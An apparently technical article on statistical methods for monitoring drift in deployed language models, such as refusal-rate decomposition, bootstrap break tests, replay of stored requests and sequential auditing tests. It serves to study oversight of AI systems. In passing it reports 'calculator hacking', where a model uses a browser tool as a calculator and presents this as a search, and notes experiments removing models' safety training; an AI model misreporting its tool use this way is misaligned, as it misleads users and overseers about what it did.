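To distinguish a traffic shift from a change in the model more reliably, the operator has to record how difficult each request is, as Johnston and colleagues did with their estimates of human working time. The difficulty label should depend only on the request and its context. If the labeller also sees the response, it may rate a request as more dangerous because the system refused it, and a stricter system would then look like harder traffic. The request's text alone may not be enough to judge difficulty, because "Fix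 the failing test" can take a minute in one codebase and a week in another.

A user's experience with a model can affect the success rate even when the task is the same. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was still about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task. If the share of these experienced users fell from 60% to 40%, the success rate within each task would therefore fall by about 0.6 points with no change in the model. Anthropic can't tell whether people learn to use Claude better or whether those who do well are more likely to stay, but either would have this effect. Slicing the data by time since sign-up as well as by task would correct for it.

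### Requests with no past

Suppose the assistant from the first example starts to receive long tasks that use tools, which nobody could send before. Coding falls from 80% to 40% of traffic, health stays at 20%, and tool tasks make up the other 40%. The assistant still refuses 1% of coding requests, but it now refuses 7% of health requests, up from 6%, and 4% of tool tasks. The overall refusal rate rises from 2.0% to 3.4%.

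The behaviour part needs the earlier refusal rate for tool tasks, which doesn't exist. Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing behaviour only on a shared mix, made up of the kinds of request that occur in both periods. One way to build it is to give each slice a weight proportional to

w_k w′_k / (w_k + w′_k),

which is zero if the slice is missing from either period. Here the shared mix is about 73% coding and 27% health. The 1.4-point rise then splits into three steps:

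| Step | What changes | Refusal rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Old system, old traffic | 2.00% | |
| 1 | Old traffic to shared mix | 2.36% | +0.36 |
| 2 | Old behaviour to current behaviour | 2.64% | +0.27 |
| 3 | Shared mix to current traffic | 3.40% | +0.76 |

Only the second step, 0.27 points, is evidence that the system has changed. More than half of the rise comes from the last step, which includes the new tool tasks. The operator can't tell from the logs whether the old system would have refused more or fewer of these tasks. To find out, they would have to run the tasks on the old version, if it still exists.

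For text inputs that don't divide neatly into groups, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each input came from. Inputs whose period it can't predict confidently are common to both periods and receive the most weight. An operator could do this with numerical representations of prompts, but the result would depend on whether those representations capture the features that affect refusals.

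A category of request can also appear in both periods but be too rare in one of them to compare reliably. Website navigation fell from 5.3% to 1.7% of Bing Copilot conversations in six months. A random sample of 10,000 conversations at the end of that period would contain only about 170 of them, and a 3% refusal rate among those would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The operator could grade more requests from small categories, as long as the standardised rate keeps its original weights.

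### A grader that reacts to the request

Replacing the grader can create false drift, but so can a frozen grader if its mistakes depend on the kind of request. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether each conversation completed its task. In a sample chosen to test the grader, two people agreed with each other on only 62% of conversations, and the grader agreed with one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement would be higher on ordinary traffic, at 72% and 81%.

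Many of the WildChat conversations that the grader marked as incomplete had no clear task, such as those where the user only wrote "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the measure partly as an indicator of how concrete the user's request was. Suppose the grader marks every such greeting as incomplete and 90% of real tasks as complete. If greetings fall from 10% to 5% of a slice, the measured completion rate rises from 81% to 85.5%. The operator could mistake this for an improvement in the model, even though neither the model nor the grader has changed.

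Comparing the grader with human graders only at launch would not catch this. The operator needs to repeat the comparison on recent traffic and look at the grader's errors separately for each kind of request.

### Users who adapt to the model

A change in the model can cause a change in traffic, although the decomposition treats traffic and behaviour as separate quantities. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a randomised experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

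The DALL-E 3 group's images were closer to the target than the other group's by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote 24% longer prompts. Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
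| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The better model accounts for 0.0084 of the gain (51%) when measured with the old prompts, and 0.0144 (88%) with the new ones. The difference is the interaction between model and prompts, since longer prompts helped mainly when the model could follow them. Running the new prompts on the old model gained only 0.0020, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so the 88% is uncertain. Still, the example shows how much the share credited to the model can depend on which prompts are used as the base.

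Jahani and colleagues report the first split, which attributes the other half of the gain to prompting. In an operator's logs, that half would appear as a change in traffic, since people did write different prompts. But people were assigned to models at random, so the difference in models caused the difference in prompts. The mix part of a split therefore measures how much of a change came through the traffic, but it doesn't show whether the system caused the traffic to change.

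The same could happen with refusals. In the third quarter of the first example, health requests fell from 50% to 36% of traffic while the system became stricter about them. Some users may have stopped asking because of the refusals. If so, the system caused part of the fall in health traffic that kept the aggregate refusal rate steady.

If the operator randomly chose which users received an update first, comparing them with everyone else would show the update's total effect, including any adaptation by users. Running the same prompts through both versions would isolate the direct effect. Neither comparison can replace the other, because the updated model may respond to every old prompt as before and still lead people to ask for different things.

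### Features that change how people use a product

The split between mix and behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of slices. In the earlier invented example of Codex compacting long conversations, the overall success rate fell by 2 points as compaction became more common, although the rates with and without compaction stayed the same. Slicing the traffic by compaction puts the whole fall in the mix part, but slicing it by subject puts the whole fall in the behaviour part if compaction spread evenly across subjects.

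To find out whether the deployed system has changed, an operator should define slices by what the user brings before the system acts, such as the subject, its difficulty and the user's experience. Whether a session used compaction depends partly on the harness, which is part of the system. Slicing by compaction is still useful for finding the cause of a fall, but it would wrongly attribute the fall to a change in traffic.

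The same rule applies to software that rewrites requests. In a third group of the image experiment, GPT-4 revised people's prompts without telling them before DALL-E 3 received the prompts, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. An operator who sorted requests by the revised text might see a change in traffic even though users were typing the same things as before.

Some features can count as part of either the traffic or the harness. Codex users can attach "skills", reusable instructions for a particular kind of work, and the share of weekly users who did so rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. A skill that a company writes for its own reports is part of the traffic. One that OpenAI supplies with Codex is closer to part of the harness, but the user's task often determines whether it runs. The operator has to decide in advance how to classify each kind of skill,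 and keep to that decision when comparing periods.

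## Testing behaviour with the traffic mix held fixed

Kitagawa's formula splits a change in the refusal rate into parts, but it doesn't show whether chance alone could have produced the part attributed to behaviour. To check this, an operator needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the system treats each kind of request as it did before, regardless of how the traffic mix has changed.

### Break tests when the requests change

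Economists face a similar problem with regressions, which describe how an outcome depends on measured inputs called regressors. A regression for refusals would be

Y = Σ b_k × 1(slice k) + noise,

where Y is 1 if the system refuses the request and 0 if it doesn't, and 1(slice k) is 1 for requests in slice *k* and 0 for all others. These slice indicators are the regressors, and their coefficients b_k are the refusal rates within slices. A shift in traffic changes the distribution of the regressors, while a change in the system changes the coefficients. The regression can also include a request's estimated difficulty or the age of the user's account, which would otherwise multiply the number of slices.

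Hansen (2000), in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, pointed out that the standard tests for a break at an unknown date assume that the regressors' distribution never changes. Strictly speaking, these tests therefore can't distinguish a change in the coefficients from a change in that distribution.

Suppose an operator looks for a break in the refusal rate for health requests by trying every split date between 15% and 85% of the way through the year. If health requests arrive steadily, the share that falls before the split ranges from 15% to 85%. If their daily number instead grows evenly from zero, the share ranges from about 2% to 72%. The test statistic is then more likely to be large by chance, and the usual 5% critical value gives false alarms in about 6.6% of records where behaviour did not change. The operator could remove this distortion by choosing splits by the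 number of health requests received instead of by date.

Noise that differs between slices can do more harm. Individual outcomes vary much more in a slice with 6% refusals than in one with 1%. If each slice makes up half of the traffic and the test uses a single noise level for both, it understates the noise variance in the 6% slice by about 40%. A test for a break in that slice's refusal rate would then give false alarms in more than 20% of records where the rate had not changed.

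Hansen proposed a fixed-regressor bootstrap as the remedy. Cavaliere and Georgiev (2019), in *Inference Under Random Limit Bootstrap Measures*, set out a version that allows for unequal noise:

1. For each possible split date, fit the regression with separate coefficients before and after it. Compute F, which measures how much the split improves the fit, and keep the largest value.
2. Take the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values, from the best split.
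3. Multiply each residual by a new random number from the standard normal distribution. The products are artificial outcomes that contain no break.
4. Leave every request's slice and place in the record as they were, and compute the largest F for the artificial outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times to find the critical value.

The artificial records contain the real sequence of requests, so a surge in health questions affects them the same way it affects the original records. Hansen's theory allows the regressors to jump, follow a trend or wander at random. It can't correct for a feature the regression leaves out, such as unrecorded difficulty.

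Cavaliere and Georgiev also showed that, contrary to Hansen's claim, the bootstrap does not in general reproduce the distribution of F over all the records that might have occurred, even in large samples. If the health share wanders at random, it would follow a different path in another year, but the bootstrap keeps this year's path and produces a critical value for it. They prove that the test is still valid, in that a 5% test gives false alarms in 5% of the possible years in which behaviour doesn't change.

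The test's false-alarm rate is 5% given this year's particular traffic only if a further condition holds, roughly that the traffic record contains no information about the noise in behaviour. Users who give up after a refusal could violate that condition. If the system happens to refuse unusually many health requests one week, fewer arrive the next, so the traffic partly reflects the earlier noise. Cavaliere and Georgiev simulated a simpler regression with this kind of link. The bootstrap's p-values were accurate on average but not for each path of the regressor, even with 1,000 observations.

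Refusals can also violate two of their conditions. The noise must be unpredictable from earlier data, but retries and news stories can make it predictable. Its average variance must also stay constant. If the model refuses 1% of coding requests and 6% of health requests, and traffic moves from 80% coding and 20% health to an even split, the average variance rises by over 70%. The artificial records reproduce this rise because they reuse each response's own residual, so a large distortion seems unlikely, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

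### A bootstrap test of the standardised rate

The critical value for a regression test rises with the number of slices. Even with a known break date, an F-type statistic would have to exceed 3.84 for one slice and 18.3 for ten. An operator who only needs to test one overall number can instead use the standardised rate, Σ w_k b_k, where the weights w_k stay fixed at their reference-period values.

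This rate fits the slow-change test in *Functional estimation and change detection for nonstationary time series*, because it is a smooth function of averages:

f(μ) = Σ w_k × E[Y × 1(slice k)] / P(slice k).

The numerator is the share of all requests that belong to slice *k* and end in a refusal, and the denominator is the share of all requests that belong to slice *k*. Both may drift under the null hypothesis, as long as the weighted sum of their ratios across slices stays constant. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the test on a standardised rate. The formulas below are a new derivation from Mies's general method and have not been tested on simulated or live data.

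The method needs the rate at which *f* changes with each average. Let π̂_k be the slice's share of traffic in the trailing window and b̂_k its refusal rate there. Then *f* changes by w_k/π̂_k for each unit of the numerator and by −w_k b̂_k/π̂_k for each unit of the denominator. Putting these into Mies's linear correction gives

Σ (w_k/π̂_k) × [Y × 1(slice k) − b̂_k π̂_k − b̂_k × (1(slice k) − π̂_k)].

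The two terms containing b̂_k π̂_k cancel, so the corrected contribution of one request is

c = Σ w_k × [b̂_k + 1(slice k) × (Y − b̂_k) / π̂_k].

Each request contributes the current estimate of the standardised rate plus an adjustment from its own slice. If the weights are 80% coding and 20% health, and the refusal rates are 1% and 6% respectively, the standardised rate is 2%. With traffic now evenly split, the raw rate is 3.5%.

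| Next request | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, answered | 0.020 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.01) / 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Coding, refused | 0.020 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.01) / 0.5 | 1.604 |
| Health, answered | 0.020 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.06) / 0.5 | −0.004 |
| Health, refused | 0.020 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.06) / 0.5 | 0.396 |

When the model refuses 1% of coding requests and 6% of health requests, the contributions in each category average 0.020. Their overall mean therefore stays at 2.0% for any traffic mix, even though the aggregate refusal rate has risen to 3.5%. The operator then applies the cumulative sum and block bootstrap already described to these contributions.

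Holding the mix fixed costs precision when a slice becomes rare. For independent responses, the variance of the average of *n* contributions is

(1/n) × Σ w_k² b_k (1 − b_k) / π_k.

The share π_k is in the denominator, so halving it doubles that slice's part of the variance. In the example, health keeps its 20% weight while its share of traffic falls:

| Health share of traffic | Standard error with 10,000 responses | Responses needed for the original precision |
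|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.14 points | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.17 points | 15,400 |
| 5% | 0.23 points | 27,000 |
| 1% | 0.48 points | 121,000 |

Mies's conditions also rule out shares that approach zero. The operator could merge rare slices, but if the merged slices have different refusal rates, a shift in traffic between them will look like a change in behaviour.

A product launch can move the mix overnight, and Mies's proof excludes such jumps because the window needs time to catch up. The practical damage depends on what else changes. If the true share is π_k and the true refusal rate is b_k, slice *k* adds on average

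w_k × [b̂_k + (π_k/π̂_k) × (b_k − b̂_k)].

When b̂_k is accurate, an outdated share does not affect this average, so a launch that changes only the mix should cause few false alarms. It will, however, temporarily raise or lower the variance of the contributions.

If the launch also brings a new system prompt, the two errors multiply. Suppose the health share jumps from 20% to 50% and health refusals rise from 6% to 7%. The standardised rate has risen by 0.2 points, but the contributions initially suggest a rise of 0.5 points. The operator would correctly conclude that behaviour had changed but would overestimate the change. A slice that the launch creates has no reference weight, so the test leaves it out until the operator chooses a new reference period.

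An operator who plans ahead can avoid most of these problems by setting grading quotas. If they grade 800 random coding requests and 200 random health requests every day, the plain average of the 1,000 grades is the standardised rate with weights of 80% and 20%. They can then use a CUSUM or Zhou's test for a mean, and a jump in the traffic mix has no effect. A service with 20,000 requests a day can fill the health quota even if health falls to 1% of traffic. The operator has to sort requests into slices before choosing which to grade, but a classifier that needs little compute can do that. The corrected contributions are still useful for old records collected without quotas.

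No test of the standardised rate can detect changes that cancel out. If coding refusals fall from 1.0% to 0.5% and health refusals rise from 6% to 8%, the weighted sum stays at 2.0%. The regression test could detect this, because it allows each coefficient to change separately.

### Replaying stored requests

With replay, the operator sends stored requests through both the current system and an old version pinned exactly as it was. Since both versions receive identical requests, a shift towards harder questions within a slice can't be mistaken for a change in the system. Running old and new requests through both versions gives a two-by-two design, shown here with invented refusal rates.

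| | Old requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| New system | 2.6% | 4.25% |

The effect of the system is the difference down each column, which is 0.6 points on the old requests and 0.75 on the new ones. The differences across the rows show the effect of the traffic.

Replay also removes much of the sampling noise. Suppose the old system refuses 3.0% of 10,000 requests and the new one refuses 3.5% of the same 10,000, with 0.3% refused only by the old system and 0.8% only by the new. The difference of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.10 points. With separate samples of 10,000 requests, the standard error would be 0.25 points, so a comparison without replay would need nearly six times as many requests for the same precision.

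The nearest published example comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed conversations to predict how a new model would behave after release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. To find the sources of error, they compared GPT-5.4's rates on replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, on replayed conversations from its own deployment, and in production.

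The first two rates differ only in the conversations, so they measure the effect of traffic on an unchanged model. In the worst category, traffic changed the rate by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that effect may have come from GPT-5.2's own earlier replies, which were included in the stored conversations. The gap between replay and production was larger in the worst cases, even when the model and the source of the conversations were the same. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, the rate predicted from replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the production rate was 35.2. An operator who compared last month's replay with this month's live traffic could mistake such a gap for a twentyfold increase in the behaviour.

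The operator should compare replayed responses only with other replayed responses. The operator should also replay old requests through the old system and check the results against the original logs. If they don't match, something in the replay setup differs from the original deployment.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its predictions of production rates, which is large compared with a slow drift such as a rise in refusals from 3.0% to 3.5%, a factor of only 1.17. That figure may not apply to refusals, because the predictions were mostly for much rarer behaviours. Comparing two systems inside the same replay setup should also cancel some of the error. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to give a useful measurement for behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

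Privacy restricts which requests an operator may replay. OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and their requests may differ from other users'. If the share of users who give permission changes, the stored sample can shift even when overall traffic doesn't. A company that deletes conversations after a month can't replay last year's requests, but it could still keep anonymous counts of refusals in each slice and test a standardised rate.

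Outsiders can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. OpenAI notes that WildChat's contributors explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified chats in return for free access. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production data.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the model acts on a world that keeps changing. One session can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository and temporary network failures. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes "live" replay, which runs the original plan against today's systems, from "mock" replay, which gives a new model the recorded tool outputs. Live replay mixes changes in the model with changes in the world, and could repeat harmful actions. Mock replay keeps the world fixed, but has no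 recorded output to return if the new model makes a call the old one never made.

OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools. In a test on coding sessions, the researchers gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the repository as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some outside sources. A separate model was used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. Simulated sessions passed as real 49.5% of the time with the extra material, compared with 11.6% without it. Random guessing would give 50%.

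OpenAI applied the method to 120,000 sessions from its own employees. When it replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the originals within their error bars. This is encouraging for large companies, but a small operator is unlikely to have such a database or simulator. Copying the original session into the simulator might also favour a model that acts like the old one, because the simulator has real results for those actions and has to simulate the rest.

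### Reweighting without slices

When the old version no longer exists, the operator can reweight logged requests so that both periods have a similar mix. With slices, this gives the standardised rate. Without them, the classifier used by Cai and colleagues can supply the weights. For equal numbers of old and current requests, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a request with features *x* comes from the current period.
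2. Weight each old request by π(x) and each current one by 1 − π(x).
3. Compare the two weighted refusal rates.

All the weights in Cai and colleagues' method lie between zero and one, which helps keep any one request from dominating. Making current traffic resemble all of the old traffic would instead require a weight of (1 − π)/π. A current request that looked 99% likely to be old would then have a weight of 99 rather than 0.99.

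They prove that, with enough independent data and a suitable classifier, the estimates are approximately normal and bootstrap confidence intervals are valid. This holds even if the classifier converges more slowly than the final estimate. The independence assumption fits poorly when one user sends many similar requests. The traffic mix shared by two periods also changes with each new pair of periods. The comparison can therefore show whether behaviour changed between March and September, but the points on a chart of successive comparisons would not be directly comparable.

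Their experiments, which used ordinary prediction models, show how a diagnosis can guide the next step. In the employment example, the missing input was education, which they had deliberately left out. Retraining the model with education included raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

Another experiment used a model trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. The method correctly attributed the loss of accuracy to the mix of people, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting couldn't supply the missing cases. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

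The choice of features can change the diagnosis. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images from different years, one of which learned features designed to make the periods hard to tell apart. For that classifier, the method attributed less of the accuracy loss to a shift in the inputs and more to a changed relation between inputs and labels, although it was no more accurate than the other classifier on the newer images. Text embeddings that did not capture difficulty could have the same effect on refusal data.

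### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies reweighting to a running stream rather than to finished records. It gives each new observation a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the observation is compared with a reference set, and raises an alarm when low or high values become too common.

Suppose the reference set has 800 coding requests with 8 refusals and 200 health requests with 12 refusals, for an overall refusal rate of 2%. If refusals count as more unusual than answers, each new refusal receives a random p-value between 0 and about 0.02. When traffic shifts to half coding and half health requests, the same system refuses 3.5% of requests, so too many p-values fall in that range. *WATCH* corrects for this by giving each reference coding request a weight of 0.625 and each reference health request a weight of 2.5. Refusals then make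 up 3.5% of the weighted reference set, and the p-values are evenly spread again.

The method then places imaginary bets against an even spread. After each p-value *p*, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, and it can divide its wealth among these bets. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth stays constant, and such a process is a martingale. The chance that the wealth ever reaches *c* times its starting value is at most 1/c, so an alarm at 100 times has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. That null hypothesis includes more than an unchanged system. The estimated weights must also be correct, and after the shift the requests must come independently from one new distribution. Traffic that keeps drifting doesn't strictly meet this condition, even though *WATCH* keeps updating the weights.

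In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs after 500 of 3,000 test cases without making the predictions less reliable. The unweighted method raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted method adapted to the shift and raised none. With images, the weighted method raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness but did at the most severe level. The relation between images and labels hadn't changed, so the alarm came from inputs too different from the reference set for reweighting to work.

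They also measured how quickly the method detected a sudden change in the relation itself, and compared it with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track prediction errors directly. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the other two have an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | *WATCH*, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | *WATCH*, run length | Error tracking, run length |
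|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The large advantage under the 1% limit mostly disappears when the methods control average run length. None of these experiments used a language model or a slow change in the relation.

*WATCH*'s bets are also poorly suited to rare yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose traffic stays the same but the system becomes stricter, and refusals rise from 2.0% to 3.5%. Ignoring noise, even the best fixed mixture of the bets would need about 14,000 requests to multiply the wealth by 100. A bet designed for refusals, like the one in the earlier e-detector, would need about 1,000. This is because *WATCH*'s bets increase the wealth almost as much for a p-value of 0.10 as for one of 0.01, although only the lower value indicates a refusal. An operator could replace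 the bets and keep the weighting.

*WATCH* diagnoses alarms with a second martingale computed only from the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor doesn't, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to a changed relation between inputs and outputs, which for refusals would mean a changed system. If both raise alarms, it attributes them to an extreme shift in the inputs. This rule is a serious weakness for language-model traffic, which is usually shifting anyway. If a system became stricter during the school holidays, both monitors could raise alarms, and the operator would wrongly blame the traffic.

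### What each method requires

| Method | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-regressor bootstrap | Outcome and features of every graded request | Correlated noise; less power with many slices |
| Bootstrap test of the standardised rate | Outcome and slice of every graded request | Rare slices; changes that cancel out |
| Grading quotas | A way to sort requests before grading | Must be in place before the drift starts |
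| Replay | Stored requests, permission to use them and a working old version | Tools and outside data are hard to reproduce |
| Cai and colleagues | Graded requests and their features from both periods | The shared mix differs for each pair of periods |
| Prinster and colleagues | A graded reference set and a graded stream | Can't separate simultaneous changes |

For routine monitoring, quotas with a CUSUM are the simplest choice, and they don't require the operator to keep conversations after grading. Replay is better for investigating an alarm, because it also controls for differences within slices. But the operator has to store a sample of permitted requests during the reference period and keep the whole deployed system, not just the model's weights, in working order.

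## How large a change has to be to matter

Suppose an operator grades a million requests in each of two quarters, with the traffic mix held fixed, and the refusal rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.031 percentage points, so the rise is about 3.2 standard errors, and any conventional test will reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. But one extra refusal per thousand requests gives the operator little reason to act.

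With enough data, a test of whether a quantity is constant will reject, because no real quantity stays exactly the same. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy slips from 95% to 94.99%. Retraining or replacing the model costs money, so the operator needs to know whether the loss in accuracy is large enough to justify the expense. Log-probability tracking also tests for exact equality, which suits a customer who wants to know whether an endpoint changed at all.

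### Testing against a tolerance

A more useful null hypothesis is that the behaviour measure b(t) stayed close to a baseline *g*:

|b(t) − g| ≤ Δ for every *t*.

The tolerance, Δ, is the largest change from the baseline that the operator is willing to ignore. The baseline can be a target or the average over a reference period. To compare two quarters, the operator rejects the hypothesis that the true change is no larger than Δ only if the observed difference exceeds Δ plus a margin for noise. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the observed rise must exceed about 0.55 points at a million requests per quarter, or about 1.0 points at 10,000. More data shrinks the margin but doesn't change the tolerance.

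Testing whether a change exceeds a tolerance takes more data than testing for any change at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, a one-sided test for any increase needs about 6,400 graded responses per quarter. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the test needs about 26,000, because only the half point above the tolerance counts as evidence.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that a change was within the tolerance. To show how small a change must have been, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports the smallest range around zero that contains the comparison's 90% confidence interval. For one model trained on partly harmful advice and tested with reasoning on, that range was ±3 points. For some other comparisons, the study could not rule out a drift of 5 points.

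### The largest deviation over time

A rate that drifts during the year may exceed the tolerance Δ in May and return within it by December, so comparing two averages can miss the change. In *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020) instead test the largest deviation from the baseline. They fit a smooth curve to the record and conclude that the rate exceeded the tolerance if the curve's largest deviation is greater than Δ by more than noise would explain.

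Setting a threshold is harder for the largest deviation than for the difference between two averages. The noise in that difference has roughly the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the true rates did in between, but the noise in the largest deviation depends on how long the true rate stays near its peak. Take a baseline of 5%, a tolerance of 0.5 points and 52 weekly samples of 10,000 responses each. If the true rate is 5.5% all year, any of the 52 weekly figures could be higher by chance, so a test at the 5% significance level needs a critical value of about 6.21%. If the true rate reaches 5.5% in only one week and is far lower otherwise, 5.88% is enough.

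The operator doesn't know which case applies. Using 6.21% is always safe, but it gives only about a 20% chance of detecting a single week at 6.0%, compared with 70% for the lower value. Bücher and colleagues therefore estimate how long the smoothed curve stays close to its largest deviation, and base the critical value on that length.

They also estimate when the curve first left the tolerance. If a refusal rate climbs by 0.05 points a week and the tolerance is 0.5 points, this date falls ten weeks after the drift began, so a search for the cause should look back well before that date.

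*Gradual changes in functional time series*, by Patrick Bastian and Holger Dette, extends the test to records with a whole curve for each period. It finds the critical value with a bootstrap:

1. Smooth the record over time and compute the residuals.
2. Find the dates and positions on the curve where the estimated deviation is close to its maximum.
3. Divide the record into long blocks separated by short gaps, and discard the gaps so that the blocks are nearly independent.
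4. Multiply all the residuals in each block by one random number from the standard normal distribution.
5. Smooth these artificial residuals and record their largest value at the places found in step 2, counting upward noise where the deviation is a rise and downward noise where it is a fall.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times to find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

The operator rejects if the largest observed deviation exceeds Δ by more than this value, suitably scaled. Unlike the basic test by Bücher and colleagues, this one allows the noise to change during the record. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, it kept false alarms to the nominal 10%, but it assumes that the average changes smoothly.

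The critical value doesn't depend on Δ, so the operator can also report every tolerance that the test rejects. If the largest estimated deviation is 0.9 points and the noise margin is 0.3, the test rejects every tolerance below 0.6. Bastian and Dette did this with 112 years of daily minimum temperatures from Boulia in Australia. At the 10% level, they could reject any tolerance up to 2.0°C for deviations from the average before 1950. This is a good way to report a result, but an operator who has already chosen a tolerance shouldn't relax it after seeing the data.

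### Tolerances in a running stream

Heinrichs adapts the method by Bücher and colleagues for monitoring. The monitor raises an alarm when the smoothed quality differs from the baseline by more than Δ plus a margin that allows for noise, correlation between readings and the number of chances for a false alarm. In simulations with constant quality, a t-test repeated without correction gave false alarms in about 80% of records, while this monitor gave them in fewer than 5%.

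In one experiment, one class rose from 50% to 90% of the data given to a simple classifier. Both classes were equally hard to recognise, so the accuracy of a model with fixed weights didn't change, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was about 5%. If one class had been harder, the same shift could have set off the alarm, so an operator should apply the tolerance to a rate standardised to a fixed mix of cases.

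The monitor needs a planned end date because it gives every date equal weight. Its smoothing also uses readings from both sides of each date, so a full estimate for a date has to wait for later readings. Heinrichs found CUSUM monitors preferable when the tolerance is zero. For a service with no end date, an e-detector with its ceiling set at the baseline plus the tolerance is a simpler choice.

### Behavioural Shift Auditing

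*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test with a built-in tolerance, ε. An auditor sends each prompt to both an approved version of a model and the current one. A scorer rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most ε.

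The test is a series of bets:

1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and a small neural network φ, which converts a score into a number between −½ and ½.
2. For each prompt, the auditor multiplies the wealth by [1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(current version's score)] / e^ε.
3. If the wealth reaches 20, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.
4. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far, so that it would have made the wealth grow fastest, and continues.

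The distance is the largest average value of φ(old) − φ(current) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. So, as in *WATCH*, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth after every bet. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 5% to 9% and the two versions' responses are independent. The best bet multiplies the wealth by about 1.3 when only the current version refuses and by about 0.7 when only the old one does.

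| Tolerance ε | Average gain in log wealth per prompt | Prompts needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0062 | About 480 |
| 0.0038 | 0.0024 | About 1,250 |
| 0.0072 | −0.0010 | Wealth shrinks |

In the last row, no bet is profitable after the charge, so the test will probably never detect the change. Yet for a yes-or-no score, the distance can be almost as large as the difference in rates, here 0.04, which is more than five times the tolerance. This example is an exception to Richter and colleagues' statement that a profitable bet exists whenever the distance exceeds ε. For small changes, the gain from betting grows with the square of the change, while the charge grows in proportion to ε. An operator therefore shouldn't read ε as a number of percentage points.

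This matters less in the paper's experiments, because Richter and colleagues estimate distances from the network's average gain per prompt, which is directly comparable with the charge. In their first experiments, they set ε to zero. They removed the safety training from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each along the way, and compared the toxicity of these versions' responses with that of the original models' responses. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs with 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

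In the same study, a conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave at most 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, those rates amount to two false alarms against one or none. This is weak evidence for the betting test, and its theoretical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

Next, they trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as classification and turning code into text, and tested whether its toxicity had changed. They set the lowest tolerance, 0.0038, by comparing the original model with itself at different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected a change in all five retrained models in every run of up to 4,000 prompts, but it stopped detecting these changes at high tolerances.

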